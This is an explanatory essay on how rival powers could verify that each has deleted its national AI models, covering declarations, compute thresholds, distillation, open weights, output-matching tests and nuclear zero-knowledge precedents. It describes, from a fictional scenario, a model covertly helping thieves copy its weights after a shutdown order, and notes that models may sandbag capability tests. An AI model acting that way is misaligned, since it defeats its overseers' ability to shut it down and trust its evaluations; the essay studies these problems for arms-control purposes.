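# Verifying that rival powers have dismantled their national AI systems

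## The joint successor and the promise to retire the old systems

Verifying AI dismantlement means giving one state good evidence that another has given up its most advanced AI. The problem arises from a proposal for ending an AI race, in which rival powers would design one AI system together, a joint successor, and each would then retire, or dismantle, the systems it had built alone. Each power would delete its covered models, decommission or convert the hardware that ran them, and stop training new ones. A covered system is any model, derivative or facility that the parties have agreed to dismantle.

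No states have signed such an agreement. A power that secretly kept an advanced model would have both the joint successor and a private capability that its rival had given up. Both governments can foresee this, so neither has much reason to delete anything until it can check what the other has deleted.

### Weights, training and compute

Today's advanced AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A computer finds the weights during training by running the network over enormous amounts of data and adjusting them a little at a time so that the output comes closer to the desired one. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast in the form of a story, gives the example of a network early in training that outputs "you" after the words "Pleased to meet". After training on roughly an internet's worth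 of text, the network has knowledge and skills that nobody put in by hand. Engineers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints, so a single training run leaves many versions of a model on disk.

Inference means using a finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can do it without the training data or the people who built the model.

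Compute means both the specialised chips used for training and inference and the work those chips do. Researchers measure that work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 took $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and training GPT-4 took $2 \times 10^{25}$, nearly seventy times as much. Work on that scale needs buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity, both of which outsiders have some chance of noticing.

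A model's weights are a file, however much they cost to train. In *AI 2027*, a leading model's weights take up several terabytes, which would fit on one or two ordinary commercial hard drives.

Distillation trains a new model on another model's outputs, so that the new one acquires much of the other's ability. The new model's weights need not resemble the original's. A power that deletes a model but keeps a good distilled version of it has not given up much.

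### Trade or merge

The joint successor started as an idea about AIs rather than states. Wei Dai, a programmer known for an early design of digital money, proposed it on a mailing list about advanced AI in July 2008. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) begins with companies. Two corporations can cooperate by trading or by merging. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems but raises agency costs, the losses that arise when managers pursue their own ends instead of the owners'.

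Two AIs would face the same choice, Dai thought, but merging would suit them better. They could build a third AI and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. If $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the utility functions of the original two (a utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it), the third would maximise the expected value of

$$s\,U_A + (1-s)\,U_B,$$

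where $s$ is the share that A's wishes get. The new AI has no ends of its own to pursue on the side, so the agency costs of a corporate merger do not recur.

Much of the appeal is that each original AI only has to verify once, while the new AI is being built, that the new AI will pursue the agreed goal. Dai guessed that this is much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. The post also suggested that minds that cannot merge could each modify themselves to share a common goal, given a trusted third party to verify and enforce the change. But Dai asked who the third party would be when only two groups remain, which is already the situation of two rival great powers.

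In 2009 Dai returned to the idea under the name "secure joint construction", drawing on a proposal by Tim Freeman. Freeman had asked how one AI could prove to another what program it runs. In his solution, both parties monitor the construction of a machine to replace the first AI and check that it runs the agreed code. The first AI then shuts down and gives the new machine all its resources. Dai's only change was to have the second AI also shut down and hand its resources to the same machine. This would let AIs make binding agreements without a court to enforce them. Dai also sketched a way to program the machine so that neither side would gain by withholding resources.

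These posts assume that the old systems shut down, which is what verification of dismantlement has to establish. Both parties can witness the earlier steps and learn a lot about the new machine as it is built, but this doesn't show them whether an old one had a copy. In the discussion, one reader objected that there must be some way to observe that the irrevocable transfer has actually taken place. Dai granted that the necessary technology was "being assumed into existence". Another participant compared the scheme to two people who program a robot together, hand it their belongings and die. That last step is hard for people to fake because a person, unlike an AI system, can't be copied.

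A second gap between the 2008 argument and present systems is that Dai was writing about AIs with goals that could be stated and code that could be read. Nobody can read a neural network's goals from its weights in that way. As Kokotajlo and colleagues describe current practice, a company can write down the principles it wants a model to follow and train towards them, but it cannot check that the model has adopted them. The claim that the new AI is the easy one to check therefore looks weaker than it did. Rival powers could still watch the joint successor's training from the first day, which neither can do with models the other has already built. Even if they could fully verify the successor, they would still have to account for the old systems.

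### Consensus-1

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, applied the idea to a contest between states. It is fiction, with invented companies, written to explore one possible world. In it, rival AIs design a successor called Consensus-1 to enforce a treaty that comes with measures on chips. The story is useful as a worked example, but it is not evidence that such a treaty would be signed or would hold. The events leading up to the treaty show how a retirement can go wrong even when the order to retire is sincere.

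In the story, researchers at the American company OpenBrain find signs that their model, Agent-4, is working against them. After a week of government tests, the US President orders OpenBrain to terminate every running instance. By then Chinese hackers have taken a full copy of the weights with covert help from Agent-4, and nobody in Washington knows. The Chinese company DeepCent runs some copies for a while, then freezes them and keeps the weights in case it changes its mind. Before the freeze is complete, further copies go out to crypto-mining farms and regional cloud providers around the world. In November the weights appear on public download sites, and the American authorities cannot remove them from enough places to make a difference.

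An inspector at OpenBrain could have confirmed that every instance there was off, and the report would have been true.

In the AI Futures Project's story, Agent-4 and DeepCent's model also merge without either being retired. They combine hundreds of thousands of their instances into one interdependent organisation so that neither can defect. That would be a poor example for governments, which want the old systems retired rather than interlocked. Later the US government considers a joint pause with China and concludes that it would need mature technology to confirm that no large servers are doing AI research. It starts funding that technology only when it already needs it.

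### Correctness and completeness

Disarmament usually begins with a baseline declaration, in which each party lists its models, chips and sites for inspectors to check. Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a declaration's correctness, meaning that the listed items are what it says they are, and its completeness, meaning that it omits nothing that should be listed.

Suppose a government declares nine copies of a covered model at three sites. Inspectors can visit the sites, examine the copies and watch technicians delete them. That may be technically difficult, but the inspectors know where the copies are and what to examine. To confirm that the declaration is complete, they would have to establish that there is no tenth copy anywhere else, whether at another site, in a safe or with an agency that the declaration leaves out.

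Success with the declared copies does surprisingly little for the other claim. Let $h$ be the probability, before any inspection, that the government has kept a hidden copy. Now all nine deletions go perfectly. A government with a tenth copy would want them to go perfectly too, because it loses nothing it was counting on. If a clean inspection is certain in either case, Bayes' rule leaves the probability where it was:

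$$P(\text{hidden copy} \mid \text{clean inspection}) = \frac{h \cdot 1}{h \cdot 1 + (1-h)\cdot 1} = h.$$

This is the extreme case. A real declaration comes with purchase records, electricity bills and training logs, and a government that lies has to make them all agree. Forgers make mistakes, so a declaration that survives close checking should lower $h$ somewhat. The amount depends on how hard the records are to forge, and hardly at all on how many files inspectors have watched being deleted.

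It is also hard to verify that a country has declared all its weapons, but a hidden missile came out of a factory, takes up space and needs people to maintain it. Nuclear inspectors can compare the material that went into a plant with what came out and ask about any difference. Copying a model's weights leaves no such difference, because the original is unchanged and nothing is missing from any inventory. Copying needs only ordinary storage equipment, and someone could have made a copy years before the agreement, for a backup or a transfer between data centres, and forgotten about it.

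A declaration can also be incomplete without anyone lying. In the Agent-4 story, the American government could have listed every copy it knew of and still been wrong, because it had not noticed the theft. A rival that later found an unlisted copy would have trouble telling whether the omission was an honest mistake or cheating.

A hidden copy needs compute to run, and undeclared chips (dark compute) are physical objects that somebody made, sold and plugged in. The search for undeclared systems therefore relies heavily on finding hardware, because weights stored unused on a drive are very hard to find.

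### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Diplomacy so far is a long way from any of this. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson as saying that the two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade consultations. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the two main terms that the US government announced after Xi Jinping visited the White House later that month: a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet next by November, and a channel through which the governments can contact each other about AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.) It was unclear which incidents the channel would cover.

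Neither term covers dismantlement, and the arrangement does not provide for verification or enforcement. For those reasons, an analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) concluded that it is not arms control and classed it with confidence-building measures, voluntary steps such as the 1963 hotline that Washington and Moscow used to lower the risk of accidental war. The analysis also gave three reasons to doubt that arms control for AI is near: New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, lapsed in February 2026; cheating on AI limits would be hard to detect; and great powers are reluctant to bind themselves over a technology whose military value they cannot yet estimate.

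Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that even the incident channel would first require both governments to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

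The exchange due by November produced little that outsiders can examine. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release from the coming summit in Shenzhen. On 16 November the US government tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, over Chinese objections. Trump and Xi met three days later. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

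Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent then told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contains this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

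None of these reports describes a separate working session of the Dialogue in Shenzhen. One may have taken place quietly, or the summit may have taken its place. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

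## Which AI systems the agreement must cover

Before deleting anything, the parties have to agree on which systems the agreement covers. They could define a covered system by its name, the compute used to train it, what it can do in tests, or the purpose for which a party keeps it. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) ask how broad aims for AI can become concrete claims that another country can check. For dismantlement, this means defining covered systems by something an inspector can observe.

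### By name

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, which it lists by name in a table. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI, cites the table among its precedents.

An AI agreement could have a similar annex of models. Beside each name, the parties would record a hash of the model's weights, a short string that a standard program computes from a file. An inspector would run the same program on the file she is checking, and if the strings match, it is the listed file.

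A battleship is still the same ship after a refit, but changing one weight out of a trillion in a model changes its hash. The annex would therefore have to cover any model derived from a listed one, and a hash can't show whether one model was derived from another. A party also can't list a rival's model that it doesn't know about.

### By training compute

Legislators and treaty drafters have mostly used compute to decide which AI systems their rules cover. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the longer version of MIRI's draft, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, has three compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest models, have one each.

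| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, any training | $10^{22}$ | Advance report, and approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| MIRI draft, further training of an existing model | $10^{23}$ | Ban |
| MIRI draft, any training | $10^{24}$ | Ban |
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Presumption of "systemic risk", with extra safety duties |
| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | Safety and disclosure duties |

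Proposals for a joint laboratory are closer to the idea of a joint successor. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such plans, describes one by Bilge in which only an international laboratory could train models above $10^{23}$ FLOP, and one by Miotti and Wasil that sets the threshold at $10^{24}$. These thresholds are a hundred to a thousand times lower than California's. Laws like California's decide which companies must write safety documents, so if a model falls below the threshold, the regulator only misses some paperwork, whereas under a dismantlement agreement a rival would keep the model.

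The weights contain no record of the compute that produced them, so an inspector has to work from logs and hardware. A cluster of $N$ chips, each doing at most $r$ operations per second, can do no more than

$$C = N \times r \times t$$

operations in $t$ seconds. By MIRI's estimate, sixteen H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) would reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in about a week. The same sixteen would need about two years to reach $10^{24}$. The parties also need a counting rule, because low-precision arithmetic does more operations on the same chip. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a developer counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. Exact numbers still leave room for quarrels about measurement, as Washington and Moscow found when they spent years disputing whether a Russian missile's range broke a treaty limit.

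The larger weakness of a compute threshold is that compute is only an indirect measure of ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways around a threshold. A developer can use more compute when running a model instead of when training it, distil a larger model, or fine-tune an existing one, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Training costs also fall every year, so a fixed threshold allows steadily better models.

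MIRI's thresholds limit new training but allow existing models to stay in use. If the $10^{24}$ FLOP threshold were also used to decide which models to delete, it would have covered between 50 and 100 models by mid-2025, by Scher and colleagues' count. These included two models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1 (about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP).

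### By tested capability

MIRI's researchers would have preferred to limit capability directly, but they chose to limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. This is less of a problem for dismantlement, because the models already exist and inspectors could test them on agreed tasks, such as finding flaws in software or doing AI research. Any model that did well enough would be covered, however little compute its training took.

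*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, defines dangerous systems broadly. A system is dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to develop a system that can, or if someone could modify it to do either. Barnett concedes that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development by itself, and that benchmarks often fail to capture important abilities. The clause about modification makes assessment harder still, because an inspector would have to estimate what a model could do after someone modified it.

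A party that wants to keep a model also has an incentive to make it do badly on the tests. Its engineers could train the model to fail them and reverse the change later. The model itself might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists sandbagging among the open-ended challenges in evaluating models.

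A high score is therefore much better evidence of a model's abilities than a low one. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network and the inspectors kept the task secret, no trick by its owner can explain the result. If the model fails, its owner may simply have prepared it to fail. Parties could reasonably use tests to bring a model under the agreement, but never to exempt one.

### By purpose

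The Chemical Weapons Convention, agreed in 1992 and in force since 1997, has a general purpose criterion. Every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless a state intends it for permitted purposes, and then only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A waterworks may hold tonnes of chlorine, but the same gas in an artillery shell is a weapon. Because the ban doesn't depend on a list of chemicals, it covers ones that nobody had made when states signed. The convention's lists, called schedules, determine what states routinely declare and inspectors routinely check, but a chemical missing from them can still be a weapon.

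An AI agreement could borrow the Chemical Weapons Convention's wording and cover every advanced model unless its owner held it for permitted purposes and its type and scale fitted them. This would include unlisted, distilled and newly invented systems. However, the same weights can be used to translate contracts or plan a cyberattack, and an inspector can't tell the owner's intent from a weights file. Quantity is better evidence of intent for chemicals than for AI models. A state may keep no more than a tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research and protection, so a hundred tonnes of nerve agent would be hard to explain, but a hundred copies of a model show very little because copying costs almost nothing.

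Inspectors can compare the number of chips a system uses with its declared purpose, much as they would compare tonnes of a material. If a ministry says that its model summarises tax records but runs it on ten thousand chips, inspectors can ask why it needs so many. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* avoids the question of intent by reversing the burden of proof. It treats any unauthorised AI development that breaks its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's reasons. The treaty body can make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

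The Chemical Weapons Convention's combination of a broad ban and short lists looks like the best pattern to copy. The agreement would ban systems according to their purpose, and inspectors would use model names and compute to decide where to look first. A state could not then keep a banned model just because the annex didn't list it.

### What carries a model's ability

The definition must also specify which parts of a model a party has to give up. Technicians can erase any part that is a file, but Barnett calls proving that every copy is gone an unsolved problem.

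Ordinary training leaves copies of the model on many different chips, as Barnett points out, in addition to the saved checkpoints. A checkpoint from late in training may be nearly as good as the finished model. An early checkpoint can fall below a compute threshold that the full run exceeds. For example, the owner of a model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP could present a checkpoint saved at $9 \times 10^{23}$ as a separate model below MIRI's $10^{24}$ line and resume training later. The agreement should cover every checkpoint from a covered run, regardless of how much compute had been used when it was saved.

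Fine-tuned versions of a model are new files with slightly different weights. Compressed versions store the same weights at lower precision. Using 4 bits per weight instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with a modest loss of quality. Both kinds can be deleted like the original, but their hashes are different. A distilled version is also a file, but an inspector who finds one may not recognise where it came from.

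A party that keeps the training data and code can make the model again. Harack and colleagues use the term training plan for the data, algorithms, settings and starting point of a run, and say that anyone with a complete plan should be able to reproduce the model with only small discrepancies. A state that deleted its weights but kept the plan could therefore get back nearly the same model with one training run. It could also delete its private data and code, but much of the training data comes from the public internet.

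Know-how cannot be deleted, because engineers remember which methods worked. The parties would presumably also want some of those engineers to build the joint successor. MIRI's drafters would ban certain research and verify the ban by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. Scher and colleagues think that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Far fewer could lead such a project. In 2025 David Luan, who ran Amazon's laboratory for advanced AI, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large compute budget.

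### A flagship and its distilled copy

Suppose a company trained a flagship model with $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, above every threshold in the table, and that inspectors have watched technicians delete every declared copy. Before the agreement, the company had used the flagship to write 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of worked answers. It then trained a smaller model, with 30 billion weights, on those answers and ordinary text, 5 trillion tokens in all. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the small model needed

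$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{10}) \times (5 \times 10^{12}) = 9 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

This is just under $10^{24}$.

If the agreement lists the covered systems by name, a company can keep a small model trained on its flagship's answers unless the annex also covers derivatives. If the annex does cover them, the inspector has to show that the small model was derived from the flagship. The weights won't help much, so she would look for the flagship's answers in the training data, if the company had kept the data. The clause also needs to set a minimum share of training data that came from the flagship. So much text on the internet now comes from AI models that a ban on learning from any flagship output could cover almost every new model.

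Whether a model crosses a compute threshold depends on which computation the parties count. A recital in the EU's AI Act includes the generation of synthetic training data in a model's total. If the flagship used $10^{12}$ weights for each token, at about two operations per weight, generating its 100 billion tokens of answers took $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Including this brings the small model's total to $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is over the threshold. But a company that knew the rule would have generated only 40 billion tokens and stayed under the threshold, at $9.8 \times 10^{23}$.

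The parties could close this gap by counting the teacher's training compute toward the distilled model's total, which would put the small model above $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took a similar approach, covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than five million dollars. To apply such a rule, an inspector would again need proof that one model was distilled from the other.

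MIRI's thresholds would then let the company go on improving the small model it kept, almost without restriction. Fine-tuning it at 1% of its original compute would take $9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, below the $10^{22}$ at which a developer must report a run. Fine-tuning the flagship, which no longer exists, at the same 1% would have taken $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, fifty times the limit on further training.

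Under a capability test, the agreement can cover a small model that finds software flaws as well as the flagship did, even if inspectors don't know where it came from. But distilled models can be strong in one area and weak in others, so a test of general ability might miss the skill that mattered most to the rival.

Under the purpose criterion, the model is a covered system from the start, and the company has to justify keeping it. A hospital that runs it on four chips to sort records has a plausible case, but a military cyber unit does not. Deciding such cases requires judgement, and two governments that distrust each other may disagree.

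After dismantlement, either party could distill a private model from the joint successor by training it on the successor's answers. The definition should therefore cover models distilled from the successor as well as those distilled from the old systems.

### Models that anyone can download

Many developers publish their models' weights. A hosting site can take a file down, which deters casual users, but it can't remove copies people have already made. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the release of weights as irreversible. Open-weight models therefore limit how much capability dismantlement can remove, since no party can give up an ability that everyone, including its rival, can download.

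The floor is high because the best open-weight models are only months behind closed models on public sale. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag on 3 December 2026 by finding the first day on which a closed model on public sale had matched the best open-weight model's score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

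The lag of open-weight models varies by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap in an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. On other tasks there may be no gap. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark.

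Inspectors would gain little by searching for copies of a closed model no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The agreement should concentrate on more capable models, which on these figures means roughly the last three to seven months of progress, plus whatever companies have not released. Raschka compares only models on public sale and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A state that meant to cheat would probably hide its best private model, so its real advantage could be larger than the published lag.

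A party could also raise the floor to suit itself by publishing its own flagship model the week before the deletion deadline. To prevent this, the parties would need to ban new releases from the day they sign and persuade other countries' developers to stop too. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which even this would not be enough, because diminishing returns to scale shrink the advantage of very large models over time and actors with little compute catch up. This result depends on how fast returns diminish, which nobody knows.

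Restricting hardware would not stop people from using the open models already released either. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about 1 terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so such a model would just fit on the largest cluster that *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* leaves unmonitored. Scher and colleagues accept this continued use, and their $10^{23}$ limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from improving the released models very much.

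### Weapons and intelligence systems

Governments usually exempt their armed forces from rules on AI. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Rival powers would be tempted to write the same exemption into a dismantlement agreement, although each would fear its rivals' military systems most.

Harack and colleagues, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, concluded that states could verify rules for computation in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. But they found severe political barriers to detailed regulation of mobile devices that contain AI, such as weapons. They rate the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and limited even after five years of work. To show a rival that a missile's software complies,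 a state has to reveal something about how the missile works, which may make it easier to defeat.

This finding has less bearing on the largest models, which run in data centres, including military ones. The computer inside a drone or missile has little memory and power, so it can hold only a small model, perhaps one distilled from a much larger one. Harack and colleagues designed their data-centre methods with secret military work in mind. The parties could therefore exempt small models on board weapons and cover everything that runs in a data centre, whoever owns it. They would have to accept that some distilled ability survives in weapons, and they would have to let inspectors into military data centres. Barnett warns that states may refuse even to have the chips there counted.

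## Showing that the model handed over is the real one

Suppose an owner shows an inspector a two-terabyte file and says it is the company's flagship model. The file could instead be last year's model or an early checkpoint, with the flagship stored on a drive somewhere else. The inspector would then watch technicians delete a model the owner did not need, while the owner kept the flagship.

An inspector can't tell from the weights whether the model handed over is the real one, and the owner has a good reason not to give her a copy. If her government kept it, the inspection would have created a hidden copy.

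Customers of AI companies face a milder version of this substitution problem, because a provider can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it sells. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays for a model with 70 billion weights. From the answers alone, she can't tell it from a model a tenth of the size that happens to handle her questions well. Much of the research that could help inspectors began as an attempt to catch such providers.

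### Committing to a file

The owner would begin by publishing a hash of the flagship's weights. Nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash, so the owner can't change the weights afterwards without the inspectors noticing. The hash also doesn't reveal the weights. In *NanoZK* (2026), a system for proving what a private model computed, recovering the weights from the proof would require reversing SHA-256, a standard hash function that nobody knows how to reverse.

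The owner could still publish the hash of a decoy, since a hash only fixes which file the owner must later show to be the real model. If the inspectors revealed their test first, the owner could train a weak model to pass it and then publish that model's hash. The owner should therefore publish the hash before the inspectors choose their evidence, and preferably before anyone negotiates an agreement. A hash published on the day a model goes on sale is better still, because the owner has little reason to prepare a decoy then. Every update to the model needs a new hash.

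The commitment should also cover more than the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving which model answered a request, includes the number formats, the hidden prompts (instructions that a company adds to what the user typed) and the rule for picking each word. If the commitment left these out, an owner whose file failed the test could blame a forgotten prompt.

### Matching the file to past outputs

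The inspectors now need something that the flagship definitely produced. If the model was sold to the public, people in the inspectors' country will have used it and saved its answers. The inspectors should choose from answers that their own side collected, since the company could have used any model to write the answers in its own archive. They should prefer answers to hard problems, in case the company sent easy questions to a cheaper model.

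The next step is to run the committed file on the same inputs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests doing this kind of check in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that runs only approved code and hides its contents from the machine's operator. Both sides would first approve the test program. The owner would then load the weights, and the chip would hash them and sign the result with a private key stored inside it. If the signed hash matches the published one, the machine has loaded the committed file. The program would then run the inputs and report only whether the outputs match.

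Even the real model may not reproduce its earlier outputs exactly, so a test can't require an exact match. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking AI outputs, cites an experiment in which researchers gave one model the same input 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, even though the model always picked the most likely next token. Tiny rounding differences can change one token, which may then change everything after it.

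The program can avoid this by feeding in the recorded answer one token at a time and checking whether the committed model would have picked the next one. One disagreement then doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. Suppose, to choose round numbers, that the real flagship agrees with its own past answers on 99% of tokens and a weaker model agrees on 90%. Over $n$ tokens with a disagreement rate $e$, the expected number of disagreements is $ne$, with a standard deviation of about

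$$\sqrt{n\,e\,(1-e)}.$$

If the flagship disagrees on 1% of tokens and the weaker model on 10%, a 2,000-token test would produce about 20 disagreements for the flagship, give or take 4, and about 200 for the weaker model, give or take 13. A few pages of text would therefore be enough to tell them apart. A distilled model that agreed on 97% of tokens would be harder to detect, but inspectors could test 20,000 tokens and expect about 600 disagreements, compared with about 200 for the flagship.

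Some methods compare the model's internal calculations instead of its words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider can take any text, run it through a model afterwards and record internal calculations that match perfectly. Such a match shows only that the model can process the text, not that it wrote it.

### What a match proves

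A good match is strong evidence that the committed file is the model that produced the saved answers, or a close variant such as a compressed version. It doesn't show that the file is the only copy.

This test also can't reveal a better model that the owner never deployed. If a company sold one model and kept a stronger one for its own researchers, the model on sale would pass every test without any cheating, and no outsider would have saved answers from the stronger one. Scher and Thiergart would leave this problem to intelligence agencies, which might notice the economic or military effects of a powerful system. They add that two of the most important uses, AI development and cyber operations, may be hard to detect.

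If the owner declares an undeployed model, inspectors could check it against its training. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running parts of the training and comparing the resulting weights with the declared ones. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents a prototype that uses a security chip found in most servers to bind a model's weights to the code and data that produced them. The prototype works only for fine-tuning, and no third party had audited it when the paper was published. A training run that finished years ago has no such record.

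### Attributes and templates

Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem since the 1990s. A state that promises to dismantle a warhead could bring a fake and keep the real one, and inspectors can't open the container to check because the design is secret.

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston distinguish two ways of checking whether an object is a real warhead. In an attribute check, the parties agree on a few properties that a warhead should have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and a machine reports whether the object has them. In a template check, the machine takes a detailed measurement of the object and compares it with the same measurement of a warhead the inspectors already accept as real.

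Attributes are easier to agree on than templates, but they are also easier to fake. If the agreed minimum were two kilograms of plutonium, a state could present a container with slightly more than two and keep the rest. A model's size and its score on an agreed test are attributes too, while the comparison with past outputs is a template check. An owner could pad a weak model with useless weights until it was large enough to pass a size check.

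The most serious attempt at attribute checks was the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ran from 1996 to 2002. They wanted to find a way for the agency to monitor weapons plutonium that the two states no longer needed for defence, some of it still in secret shapes. According to a 2001 IAEA statement, the agency had to reach its own credible conclusions without learning anything about how the weapons were designed or made.

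*Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, describes a method the partners developed that did both. Detectors would measure the neutrons and gamma rays coming from a closed container. An information barrier, a device that handles the secret measurements but displays only a pass or a fail, would stand between the detectors and the inspector. Glaser and colleagues note that the system confirmed only that plutonium was present, that its mass met a minimum, and that its mix of isotopes was within limits.

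*The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a later review, reports 98 joint events over the six years and substantial technical progress. But neither state was under any legal commitment, as Shea wrote in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001), and the work ended without the IAEA using the system. The parties to an AI agreement could likewise solve much of the technical problem and still have no inspections.

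### Glaser, Barak and Goldston's protocol

An information barrier still measures the secret, so both sides have to trust the electronics. The owner worries that the device will leak the secret, and the inspector worries that it will pass a fake. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to avoid measuring the secret by adapting the zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why.

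Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* (2014) explains the idea with two cups. Alice wants to show Bob that both cups hold the same number of marbles, $N$, without telling him $N$. She prepares two buckets, each holding $100 - N$ marbles. Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If both buckets hold 100, he learns that the cups match but not what $N$ is. If the cups differ, Alice can fill the buckets unequally to compensate, but Bob's choice will expose her half the time. After five rounds, her chance of escaping detection is $1/2^5$, or about 3%.

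In the warhead version, the cups are a reference warhead and the object under inspection. The buckets are arrays of bubble detectors, small containers in which passing neutrons leave visible bubbles. Before the inspection, the owner loads each array with the exact opposite of the pattern that a real warhead would produce. The inspector chooses which array goes with which object, and both sides watch as a neutron beam passes through the objects. If the object under inspection is real, every detector ends up with the count it would have had with nothing in the beam, so the inspector sees a flat pattern with random noise.

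*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) tested this in computer simulations of a standard 19-centimetre test object made of concentric rings. Glaser and Goldston's 2015 slides, *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, present results from the paper. In the smallest diversion they show, the simulated owner removed 543 grams of tungsten from the outer ring, 7% of the object's tungsten, and the missing piece showed up in the pattern. The simulated inspection also detected when the owner replaced the tungsten with lead.

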